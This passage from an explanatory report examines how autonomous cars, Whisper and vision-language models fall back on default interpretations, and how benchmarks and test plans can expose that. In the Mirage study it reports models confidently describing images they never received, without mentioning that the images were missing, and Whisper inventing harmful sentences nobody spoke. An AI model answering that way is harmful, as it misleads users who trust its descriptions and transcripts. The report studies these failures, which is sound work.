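The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a larger problem of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which needs a driver to supervise it. NHTSA has counted nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. In crashes it reviewed, NHTSA (2026) found that the system did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or warned the driver too late. The system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

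This looks more like a sensor problem than the effect of a strong expectation, but the two can combine. The software can output "no vehicle ahead" both when the road is empty and when glare has blinded the camera. If it doesn't detect that the camera is blinded, it may report a clear road without any evidence that the road is clear.

### The car that asked about a school bus

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for school buses but drove on before the lights were off and the arms were retracted. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an update that changed how the software predicts what others on the road intend to do.

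Waymo's software is designed to keep out of the way of buses. After the update, a stopped car could determine that it was blocking the school bus and should move. In effect, the software treated a bus waiting for children as one trying to get past. The car had detected the bus and begun to yield, so the error was in its prediction of what the bus would do. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025.

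On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus, which had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car first stopped and asked a remote human agent in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove on.

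In this case, a human agent gave the wrong answer to an appropriate query from the software, which had not settled on the wrong interpretation. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent gave that answer. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after Waymo had installed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in an online registry of incidents. The Austin case suggests caution in interpreting that pattern, because cars can pass a school bus for several reasons and correcting one prediction won't remove the others.

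### Sentences written over silence

The problem also occurs in speech recognition. OpenAI's Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) compared its transcripts with the recordings and found that invented text was more common for people whose speech contained longer stretches without voice.

Koenecke and colleagues report a recording in which a speaker said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added several sentences, including one about a "terror knife" and killing a number of people.

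Like a vision-language model, Whisper writes one token at a time. During a pause, the audio provides little evidence about the next word, so Whisper's expectations about how text usually continues can determine what it writes. The correct interpretation is that nobody is speaking, and the correct output is nothing. This would explain why pauses matter, although a link between pauses and invented text doesn't prove it. (Vision-language models can make a similar mistake by reporting medical findings when they have received no image.)

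In an Associated Press report published by Fortune (2024), more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described Whisper inventing text. Koenecke found that nearly 40% of the inventions were harmful or concerning because they could misrepresent the speaker. Readers need the recording to find invented sentences, which can look just like real ones, so they can't check a transcript if a clinic deletes the audio after transcription.

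### What the records preserve

Researchers who audit a system can keep the whole input and compare it with the output. They can also examine enough cases to estimate how often an error occurs, which isn't possible from a single crash. Public records of road failures usually contain much less information.

Manufacturers write the recall reports themselves, on a standard form with a space for the cause of the defect. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in that space after the collisions with the towed pickup and in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, about cars hitting chains and gates. Waymo and Zoox left the space blank in the four later reports on school buses, floods, construction zones and smoke. Zoox filled it in for the car in the driveway, but mostly repeated its description of the defect. A report that leaves the space blank may still explain the error elsewhere. Waymo's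 account of the school-bus error appears under the description of the defect and is fairly informative.

| Record | Original input | System's interpretation | Alternatives it considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the Tempe crash | Investigators had video and a playback of sensor data | Each change of label and predicted path | Only those that were chosen at some point |
| Recall reports | Not included | A short description, sometimes vague | Not included |
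| Entry in an incident registry | Not included | Whatever the official sources disclosed | Not included |
| Audit of Whisper | Recording and a correct transcript | Full text | Not included |

An incident registry is still useful for connecting events. The Machine Record, for example, links the school-bus recall to the later inquiry and attributes each statement to NHTSA or Waymo, but it can't supply details that neither published.

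The Tempe record comes closest to showing competing interpretations. The label switched between "vehicle" and "other" for about a second, which suggests that the system was uncertain, but the published timeline gives no scores for either label. According to the NTSB, the system generated several possible paths for each object. The timeline contains only one at a time, so it's impossible to tell whether the others ever included a crossing.

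The question in Austin is the only direct evidence in these records that a system retained an alternative interpretation, but the NTSB's account doesn't include the probability the software assigned to "school bus with active signals" before sending the question.

Investigators may have even less data when a human driver is supervising. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two 2024 crashes in which Fords hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, with no recorded braking. For the San Antonio crash, one set of speed and driving-mode data ended about five and a half minutes before the impact. For the Philadelphia crash, investigators had forward-camera images taken one second apart.

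No federal rule requires manufacturers to record data from such systems, though the NTSB has recommended requirements for recording crash data. The NTSB also considers NHTSA's crash data likely incomplete.

### Telling a default from a sensor failure

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla, gives some idea of what a fuller record would contain. It asks how the system identifies poor visibility, including through confidence scores and sensor monitoring, and how long this takes. For each crash, it requests data logs, video with and without the system's annotations, and a rendering of the planned path. It doesn't specifically request the interpretations the system rejected, although its catch-all wording could cover them.

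To identify a default, an engineer would need to see the interpretations the system rejected. For each object, a log could store the score of every label and every predicted path, along with the raw sensor data and the state of each sensor. The engineer could then look for the point where the system rejected the correct interpretation.

| What the log shows | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The raw data contain no usable trace of the object | Sensor failure or poor visibility |
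| The raw data show the object, but the software doesn't detect it | Failure to see |
| The software detects the object, but gives the correct label or path a low score | A default, or weak evidence |
| The correct label and path score highest, but the car does the wrong thing | Bad decision |

The third row needs a further test to distinguish a default from weak evidence. An engineer could replay the recording with one detail changed, such as turning the Phoenix pickup to line up behind the tow truck. If the predicted path barely changes, the software was making little use of the pickup's angle. If the path changes a lot, the software was using the angle, and the engineer can look for whatever outweighed it. This test requires the raw data and the exact software version that was running, since an update may already have removed the fault.

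The log would also need to separate measurements from assumptions. When lidar first detected the woman in Tempe, the system couldn't determine her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. The timeline lists her path as "static", the same word it would use for a parked car whose speed the system had measured as zero. A field marking the speed as unknown would have distinguished the two. For a case like the one in Austin, the log should also include the images the remote agent saw, because the agent could have answered "No" either because the view of the bus was poor or because the agent misread a clear view.

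## Which tests reveal a default that ordinary accuracy hides?

Before a system goes into use, developers can change one detail of an input and run it again, much as an engineer might with a crash recording. The standard accuracy test doesn't do this. Suppose an accuracy test has 100,000 photographs of dogs, ten of which show an unusual number of legs. A model that answers "four" whatever the picture shows scores 99.99%. A model that counts the legs but gets one picture in a thousand wrong scores 99.9%, so the test ranks it lower.

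A system gives the same answer for an ordinary picture of a dog whether it relies on the evidence in the picture or on a default, so testing it on more ordinary pictures can't show which it used. A test can distinguish the two by changing the picture so that the default answer is wrong, or by removing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes.

### Pairs of pictures that differ in one feature

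*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of pictures made with image generators, each pairing an ordinary picture with a counterfactual one. The pairs are split equally among unusual counts (a chicken with six wings), relations (a mouse hunting a cat) and attributes (a blue banana). Eight models answered a yes/no question and a four-option question about every picture, one picture at a time. The four options always included the correct answers for both pictures in the pair.

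Besides accuracy on each kind of picture, the benchmark has three metrics:

accuracy drop = accuracy on ordinary pictures − accuracy on counterfactual pictures

relative prior dependency = accuracy drop ÷ accuracy on ordinary pictures

commonsense collapse rate = canonical errors ÷ all errors on counterfactual pictures

On the four-option questions, GPT-5.4 answered correctly for 94.7% of the ordinary pictures and 58.9% of the counterfactual ones. The 35.8-point drop is 38% of its accuracy on ordinary pictures, a share called its relative prior dependency. Its collapse rate was 73%.

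| Model | Yes/no: ordinary | Yes/no: counterfactual | Four options: ordinary | Four options: counterfactual | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 90.3% | 89.0% | 81.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.3% | 83.7% | 94.3% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Seed 1.8 | 91.7% | 76.7% | 91.7% | 64.7% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 94.0% | 75.9% | 95.6% | 74.4% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.3% | 75.7% | 94.0% | 64.7% | 85.9% |
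| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.3% | 72.0% | 87.3% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.3% | 64.0% | 94.3% | 53.3% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3% | 63.7% | 94.7% | 58.9% | 73.2% |
| Mean | 91.6% | 75.2% | 92.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% |

The average drop was 16.4 points on the yes/no questions and 25.7 on the four-option ones. (The paper's text gives 25.2 for the second figure, but its table averages 25.7.)

A small drop isn't always a good sign, because a model can get one by scoring poorly on ordinary pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best counterfactual scores in the table, but its small drop on the yes/no questions (−2.7 points) is partly due to its having the lowest ordinary score. Chen and colleagues suggest that a cautious model may answer "no" more often whatever the picture shows.

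The wording of some questions may also make the drop smaller. One four-option question, "What is unusual about the hands in this image?", is used for both a picture of a six-fingered hand and a picture of ordinary hands. For the first picture, the wording is a hint that the hands are unusual. The question makes no sense for the second, where the correct answer is that both hands have five fingers.

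The collapse rate can also mislead, because it is a share of errors rather than of all answers. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 300 counterfactual pictures. The version without step-by-step reasoning gave 137 canonical answers and 37 other wrong answers, while the version with it gave 134 and 16. Reasoning left the default almost unchanged, as the bias rate would have shown directly, but the collapse rate rose from 79% to 89% because there were fewer other errors.

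Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, use a score that a model can't earn without the picture:

pair accuracy = pairs with both answers correct ÷ all pairs

In a test that pairs pictures of four-legged and five-legged dogs, a model that always answers "four" gets half the pictures right but never both in a pair, so its pair accuracy is zero. Ye and colleagues also include pairs in which the picture changes but the correct answer doesn't. A model that changes its answer whenever the picture changes fails those.

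### Pictures that inherit the generator's defaults

Image generators also have defaults, so one told to draw six fingers may draw five. Chen and colleagues countered this with prompts that stated exact numbers, listed the parts from left to right and specified their positions. People then checked that each anomaly was unmistakable.

The edited pictures must be checked because a failed edit looks exactly like a default in the results. Suppose 5 of 100 pictures that should show five-legged dogs actually show four-legged ones. A perfect model will answer "four" for those five, and the test will record 95% accuracy and a collapse rate of 100%, even though the model has no default.

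Successful edits can leave traces that reveal an image was edited. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In one of them, a probe that received only the images could pick out the unanswerable cases perfectly, because masking had left visible marks. In another, the wording of the questions was enough. A model could likewise learn that animals in edited-looking images tend to have unusual numbers of legs. Testers can check for this by erasing a leg and having the same editor paint it back. The picture then has traces of editing, but the correct answer is still four.

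### How many canonical errors would chance produce?

In CounterCount, canonical answers made up 77% of errors (39.1 of 50.5 percentage points). Random errors would match the canonical answer a third of the time only if exactly one of the three wrong options was always canonical.

Alzahrani and colleagues always offered the pictured number, the usual number and two others chosen by a fixed rule. But a model that counts badly doesn't choose among these at random, because it is more likely to be off by one than by five. The rule also places the usual number nearer to the pictured number in some questions than in others.

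| Usual number → pictured number | Options | Canonical share if errors are random | Canonical share if errors go to the nearest wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 7 | 2, 4, 7, 8 | one third | none |
| 2 → 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | one third | none |
| 2 → 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | one third | half |
| 1 → 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | one third | all |

So a third is a reasonable baseline for guessing, but near misses could make any share of the errors canonical, from none to all. Near misses can't explain most of the result, however, because canonical answers were about equally common however many parts an edit had removed. If near misses were responsible, canonical answers should have been rarer after large removals. The answer options didn't create the default either, since 74% of the models' errors were still canonical when they completed a sentence instead.

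Wrong answers also cluster in tests that were not designed around a canonical answer. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,500 four-option questions from MMStar, a general benchmark. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled answers between questions. Models choose some wrong options more often than others, so errors would not be spread evenly across the three wrong options even without a default. A better baseline than one third would come from the same model's errors on similar numbers of parts in objects that have no usual number.

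### Questions that invite "yes"

Yes/no questions need extra care because vision-language models tend to answer yes, a bias that *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) investigates. In the yes/no examples that Chen and colleagues print, "yes" is always the commonsense answer, as in "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" A model that always answered yes would score 100% on the ordinary pictures and 0% on the counterfactual ones, which would look like an overwhelming default.

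Signal detection theory separates a model's ability to tell two kinds of picture apart from its lean towards one answer. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies it to questions about whether two photographs show the same animal. The inputs are the hit rate H, which is how often the model answers "yes" when that is correct, and the false-alarm rate F, which is how often it answers "yes" when that is wrong:

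d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the model can't tell the pictures apart, and a negative c means it is biased towards answering "yes".

Suppose two models answer "Does this dog have four legs?" for ordinary and five-legged dogs.

| | "Yes" for four legs | "Yes" for five legs | d′ | c |
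|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 80% | 1.21 | −1.45 |
| Model B | 60% | 17% | 1.21 | 0.35 |

Model A is right about only 20% of the five-legged dogs and Model B about 83%, yet both distinguish five-legged dogs from four-legged ones equally well. Accuracy on the five-legged dogs alone would suggest that Model A can hardly detect the extra leg.

These numbers still don't show why Model A tends to answer "yes". It could be defaulting to four legs for any dog, or it could answer "yes" to any question. Asking both whether a five-legged dog has four legs and whether it has five distinguishes the two explanations.

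| Model's tendency | "Does it have four legs?" | "Does it have five legs?" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the fifth leg | No | Yes |
| Defaults to four | Yes | No |
| Agrees with everything | Yes | Yes |

### Neutral questions, lists of options and false hints

An open question such as "Describe this person" shows what a model mentions unprompted. A forced choice can expose a default that doesn't appear in those answers. Most of the models that described hidden figures without mentioning gender guessed "male" for most florists when forced to choose. But a forced choice can also produce a preference that would never have affected the model's ordinary answers, and listing the options cues both the unusual answer and the usual one.

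*V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open questions across 12 models. It used 4,026 questions, half in each format, based on about 800 images from two existing collections. The questions have three levels of difficulty. Level 1 pairs an odd picture with a neutral question. Level 2 pairs an ordinary picture with a prompt that makes a false statement about it. Level 3 pairs an odd picture with a false statement that matches what people would expect to see.

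| Multiple-choice accuracy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.05% | 78.81% | 95.36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.48% | 83.11% | 77.15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.23% | 59.60% | 54.97% |
| Seed 1.6 | 62.25% | 69.87% | 50.66% |

Seed 1.6 lost nearly 12 points when a false hint supported its default interpretation, while Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better with the hint. Wang and colleagues suggest Gemini may detect strong conflicts and return to the visual evidence. A simpler possibility is that the hint helps by naming the feature that matters. The statements at Levels 2 and 3 are always false, so a model could also do well by rejecting whatever the prompt claims. Adding true statements would show whether a model does this.

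The benchmark's main metric, the Visual Robustness Score, combines accuracy with "resistance", which is the share of answers that avoid the expected or suggested wrong answer:

score = 2 × accuracy × resistance ÷ (accuracy + resistance)

If a model is 60% accurate and all its errors are the expected ones, its resistance is also 60% and its score is 0.60. If none of them are, its resistance is 100% and its score is 0.75. At the same accuracy, a model scores higher when fewer of its errors are the expected ones, so the score is useful for studying defaults but less useful to someone who needs the right answer.

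In Wang and colleagues' breakdown of errors, 31.91% of multiple-choice answers followed the bias, compared with 17.1% of open ones. Other errors were much more common in open answers (33.32%). The multiple-choice options may have strengthened the default, or they may only have prevented the models from making other errors. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the breakdown counts 59.0% of multiple-choice answers as correct, while the main results average about 73%.

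### Taking the picture away

If a model gives the same answer with and without a picture, it probably didn't need the picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University used this idea in *Mirage* (2026) to test leading models from late 2025. They first sent 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" with no image attached. On average, the models described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time, without mentioning that it was missing or expressing any doubt. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave a Texas licence plate number. When the researchers also instructed the models to rely on the visual evidence, most models described nonexistent details 90% to 100% of the time.

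Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

These percentages include lucky guesses. On a benchmark of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and about 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Guessing alone would score 20%. Ye and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the guessing rate from both scores:

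corrected share = (accuracy without image − guessing rate) ÷ (accuracy with image − guessing rate)

For GPT-5.1, this gives 23.9 ÷ 45.5, or about 52%. The correction can reverse the impression a benchmark gives. A small model that Ye and colleagues tested kept 83% of its accuracy on one benchmark and 85% on another, but the corrected figures were 27% and 66%.

Results also depend on whether a model guesses when the image is missing. In the audit by Degtiarev and colleagues, 67.5% of GPT-5 nano's answers contained no readable choice when the images were missing, compared with 10.3% when they were present. If a test counts refusals as wrong, a model that declines to guess will seem more dependent on the image than an equally uninformed model that guesses. The Stanford benchmark prompts mostly told the models to choose an answer, which avoids this problem but discourages the honest reply that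 no image had arrived.

Telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess can underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried.

Part of the problem is that some benchmark questions can be answered without the image. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 practice questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions it had not seen, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the questions contain exploitable patterns, but not that the other models exploit them. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends that designers run this kind of check before releasing a benchmark.

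Asadi and colleagues also propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 77% of a microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remaining questions. With five options per question, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on about 49% of the questions, so the method may have deleted many sound questions.

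The 15.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing, which makes sense because the cleaning removes every question the model answered correctly without the picture. The remaining questions work somewhat like counterfactual images, since a model that repeats its picture-free answer will always be wrong. This cleaning needs no edited pictures, but it favours questions that the models find hard for any reason.

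A model asked about a missing picture doesn't always give the most ordinary answer. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of missing medical image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but overall the model named diseases more often. Doctors may be more likely to photograph and publish an unusual mole than a harmless one, so what is usual in the training data can differ from what is usual in life.

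### Hiding part of the picture

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from removing the whole image. The researchers tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions such as whether a picture contains a baseball glove. Without images, accuracy fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, about what guessing would achieve. The wording of these questions offers few clues to the answers, unlike that of many questions in the Stanford study.

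Models seem to need vision to do well on POPE, but perhaps not much of it. When Lan and colleagues blacked out 75% of each image, the models still scored 76% to 81%. The researchers also tested pictures that contained the object in question, covering only that object. The models had answered "yes" for 93% to 99% of the originals, and still did for 67% to 94% of the altered pictures.

Those answers aren't necessarily mistakes, because a glove-shaped black patch at the end of a baseball player's arm is good evidence of a glove. Covering a whole rectangle around the object, which hides its outline, reduced "yes" answers to between 44% and 84%.

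Replacing the object is a fairer test because the correct answer changes. Lan and colleagues used an AI image editor to swap each object for an unrelated one and asked six models the original question. They still answered "yes" for 27% to 63% of the pictures. (If a picture contained a second glove that the editor left alone, "yes" would still be right.)

Covering an object often weakened a model's preference for "yes" without changing its answer. Lan and colleagues measured this preference as the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no". A test that recorded only the answers would have missed the effect of covering the object.

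Lan and colleagues also offered "unknown" as a third answer. With no image, six of the seven models almost never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. When heavy noise covered the image, two models chose it about 80% of the time, while the other five rarely did.

### Asking the same question many times

When a model's probabilities aren't available, repeating a question gives an estimate of them. If a model answers "five" in 3 of 20 runs, it gives that answer some probability but usually answers something else. Even if it never answers "five", that answer may still have a substantial probability. Ten answers of "four" in a row, as with the five-legged wolf, are compatible with a probability of up to 26% for all other answers combined (at the 95% confidence level). Two hundred in a row would lower that limit to 1.5%.

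Repeating a test also helps separate knowledge from lucky guesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) describes testing a model three times on each of 522 visual tasks without the images. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time, so most of its successes were probably lucky guesses. After a single run, some of the tasks it guessed correctly would have seemed not to require vision.

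Asking a system the same question repeatedly doesn't show whether a consistent answer is correct, and answers may vary more because of random sampling than because the picture is ambiguous. Repetition also reveals little when the system is set to always give its most probable answer.

### Pictures that no model has met

A model that has trained on a well-known picture of a five-legged dog can answer correctly without counting the legs. Public benchmarks are likely to end up in training data, so part of the improvement on VLMBias since 2025 could come from familiarity with its pictures. Asadi and colleagues found a hint of similar familiarity in Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy on two other tests without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark. V-FAT has the same weakness because its images come from collections that were already public.

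Newly made pictures avoid the problem for a while, but they may repeat a familiar kind of oddity. If a model has learned that dogs in test pictures often have five legs, it could do well on new pictures of five-legged dogs and fail on a dog with two tails. Varying the kind of oddity guards against this.

Ye and colleagues generate their pictures with a program that also supplies the correct answers, so they can make new pictures at will without anyone having to label them. In one example, the question asks for the horizontal position of the lowest point on a plot, which moves from −1 to 6. No one expects the lowest point on a plot to be at −1, so the test shows whether a model reads the picture, but not whether it would resist a strong expectation. Testing a default requires a picture that shows a familiar subject in an unfamiliar way.

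### Keeping people's disagreements

CounterCount's human scores use only the majority's answer for each picture, which hides how much people disagreed. If 24 of 25 people count five legs on one dog and 13 of 25 count five on another, the majority answer for both is "five". A model that answers "four" makes a much more understandable error on the second dog than on the first, but both errors count the same.

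If testers keep all 25 answers, they can compare them with repeated answers from a model. A simple way to measure the gap is to add up the differences in each answer's percentage and halve the total. If 60% of people see a duck and 40% see a rabbit, a model that always answers "duck" has a gap of 40 points, while a model that answers "duck" 60% of the time and "rabbit" 40% of the time has a gap of zero. Both models could get full marks on a benchmark that accepts either animal.

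Disagreement between human judges can also expose faults in a test. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that they have received the wrong image, by replacing the right one with a blank image, an unrelated image or a different image of the same kind. Two people who judged samples of the models' responses disagreed on 13 of 140 cases with a blank image and 46 of 140 with a different image of the same kind. Any single label would make the same-kind cases look more clear-cut than they are.

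Agreement among models isn't a substitute for human labels. On 134 of the 1,500 MMStar questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the official answer. Some of those official answers are probably wrong, but a default shared by the models would produce the same pattern. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore treat these 134 questions as cases for people to review.

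People sometimes disagree because they are careless or understand the question differently, and those who only glance at a picture also fall back on default interpretations. Testers should record how long people had and whether anyone warned them about odd pictures.

### A test plan for one system

Suppose a team wants to know whether a particular model defaults to four when it counts animals' legs. It could make 200 new sets of pictures, each with these versions:

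| Version | What it checks |
|---|---|
| An ordinary four-legged animal | Whether the model can do the basic task |
| The same animal with a fifth leg | Whether visible evidence can overturn the usual number |
| The same animal with one leg erased and repainted | Whether traces of editing change the answer |
| Two invented objects, one with four leg-like parts and one with five | Whether the model can count such parts when no number is usual |
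| No picture | Which number the model supplies without evidence |

The parts of the invented objects should match the animal's legs in size and spacing. The model would answer the main question, "How many legs does this have?", 20 times for each picture, each time in a separate conversation and with no list of options. The team would also ask for a neutral description and ask yes/no questions about both four and five legs.

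At least 25 people who had been given no warning would answer the same main question. Each would see only one version from a set, and the team would keep every answer. The team would separately analyse pictures on which fewer than, say, 90% of people agreed. It should choose that threshold before testing the model, so that the results can't influence the choice.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it allows |
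|---|---|
| "Five" for the five-legged animals, "four" for the other animals | The model uses the legs, and no default hides them in pictures this clear |
| "Four" for all the animals, correct counts for the invented objects | The model can count such parts but defaults to four on a familiar animal |
| "Four" for all the animals, wrong counts for the invented objects | The model counts poorly and falls back on the usual number, so better perception might be enough to fix it |
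| Scattered wrong numbers for both the five-legged animals and the invented objects | The model counts poorly, with little sign of a default |
| "Five" for the repainted animals as well | The model may be reacting to the editing, so its correct answers on five-legged animals prove little |
| "Four" with no picture, but correct counts with one | The model has an expectation and the picture overrides it |
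| Mostly "four", but "five" in some runs | The alternative survives, and an application that shows only one answer will usually hide it |
| People disagree about the picture | There is no single right answer, and the team should compare the model's spread of answers with people's |

With 200 animals, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The 20 repetitions don't reduce it much, because they reuse the same animals. If the model does default to four legs, finding where it loses the fifth would still take probes or patching.

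The planned test makes five-legged animals far more common than they are in life, so a model that answers "four" could be relying on real-world frequencies that don't apply to the test. The team could repeat the test after telling the model what share of the animals have an extra leg. If most of its wrong answers then change to "five", the model had already detected evidence of the extra leg but gave it too little weight. If they stay at "four", the unrealistic frequency is a much weaker explanation for the errors.

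## What keeps other interpretations open, and at what cost?

A system that detects a possible fifth leg still needs a rule for when to mention it. Let p be the probability of the alternative, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. The system should mention the alternative, or act on it, if:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Suppose the fifth leg has a 9% chance of being real, and the loss is 100 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. The expected loss is 9 if the system doesn't report the leg and 0.91 if it does, so it should report it. Over 100 such pictures, the expected total would be 900 from nine misses if it never reported the leg, and 91 from 91 false alarms if it always did.

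The same rule gives a threshold of F ÷ (F + M), which here is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. When F and M are equal, the threshold is 50%.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Adding "possibly five" to a caption wastes a second of someone's time, whereas braking hard on a motorway can cause a crash. A car could reasonably slow down for a possibility that doesn't justify an emergency stop. Low thresholds also produce many false alarms. At a threshold of 1%, up to 99 in 100 alarms can be false, and people may start to ignore them.

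The rule depends on an accurate probability. If a system estimates the chance of a fifth leg at one in 10,000 when it is really 9%, the left side shrinks to 0.01 and the system stays silent.

### Warnings, reasoning and tools

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models in CounterCount that some images were altered and told them to count only what the image showed. Vo and colleagues tried two prompts on VLMBias, one telling the models not to assume anything from prior knowledge and another asking them to double-check an answer they had just given.

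| Change | Models | Gain on altered pictures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about altered images | 16 | 4.3 points | Little effect on ordinary pictures |
| Step-by-step reasoning (CounterCount) | 4 | 3.8 points | Up to 16,384 tokens, against 128 without it |
| "Do not assume from prior knowledge" | 5 | 1.9 points | One more sentence to process |
| Request to double-check | 5 | 2.7 points | A second answer to every question |

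These gains are about as small as the 3.3 points from boosting attention inside the models. The warning did little harm to results on ordinary pictures, perhaps because it had little effect on anything. A model that responded more strongly to the warning might report extra legs that aren't there.

In VLMBias, the accuracy of reasoning models rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then fell. Canonical answers kept becoming rarer, so the longest runs increasingly ended in other wrong numbers. Long reasoning may not be what causes these errors, because models may reason longest about the hardest pictures. o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36.1% of the questions.

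Some models can also run code to crop or enlarge a picture. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini this ability through ChatGPT, but it used the tools on only 29.66% of questions. It was right 51.59% of the time when it used them, but its overall score was 25.08%, compared with 23.18% for the version without tools. The model chose when to use the tools, so the 51.59% may partly reflect easier questions.

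o4-mini used tools on 39.56% of the animal questions. It answered 8.33% of those correctly and gave the usual number of legs for 79.17%. All its correct leg counts came from questions where it used tools, so the tools probably helped a little, but looking more closely rarely changed the default answer. The version with tools took about 11 seconds per question on average, and almost 17 on the patterned grids.

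*Seeing What Is Actually There* gave models ready-made crops and enlargements of the relevant region, so they did not have to choose where to look. These helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but had little or even a negative overall effect on several open models. The researchers also knew where the altered part was, whereas a system in use would have to search the whole picture or guess where to zoom in.

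### Solved examples in the prompt

Examples can help much more than warnings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put up to 32 pictures with correct answers before each question. The tasks covered leg counts, animal colours, traffic sign shapes, the direction an object faces and the relative position of two objects. Where possible, half the examples were ordinary and half were altered.

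With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The tradeoff was clearer in leg counting.

| Change in leg-counting accuracy with 16 examples | Altered animals | Ordinary animals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +32.6 points | −7.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | +29.4 points | −6.3 points |

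If missing an extra leg and miscounting an ordinary animal are equally bad, the examples are worth using with the larger model only when more than about 18% of the animals are altered. If one animal in 10,000 is altered, the examples would add about 630 errors on the ordinary animals and raise the chance of counting the altered one correctly by about 0.3. They would then be worth using only if missing an extra leg were more than 2,000 times as bad as miscounting an ordinary animal.

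Wang and colleagues conclude that the models could often count the legs already, but that their expectations overrode the evidence. The examples may also have changed those expectations, since eight altered animals are evidence that the next one will be altered too. Both explanations imply that the models had usable evidence of the extra leg.

Examples helped less when the models lacked the underlying skill. Gains shrank for animals with four or five legs, and examples didn't reliably help with counting 8 to 16 plain shapes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, examples lowered accuracy on altered pictures of object direction by 11.5 points. Examples also use memory and slow the answer.

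Vo and colleagues had less success with just two examples, one four-legged animal and one five-legged. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the altered animals rose from 9.52% to 25.27%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.18% to 1.84%. Some of o4-mini's responses also expressed doubt about whether the examples' labels were right.

With a further hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1's accuracy reached 60.81%. The same hint cut the share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number of legs from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only to 8.30%. Every animal in this test was altered, so the results don't show how many extra legs the models would have reported on ordinary animals if given the same hint.

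### When a question fits several objects

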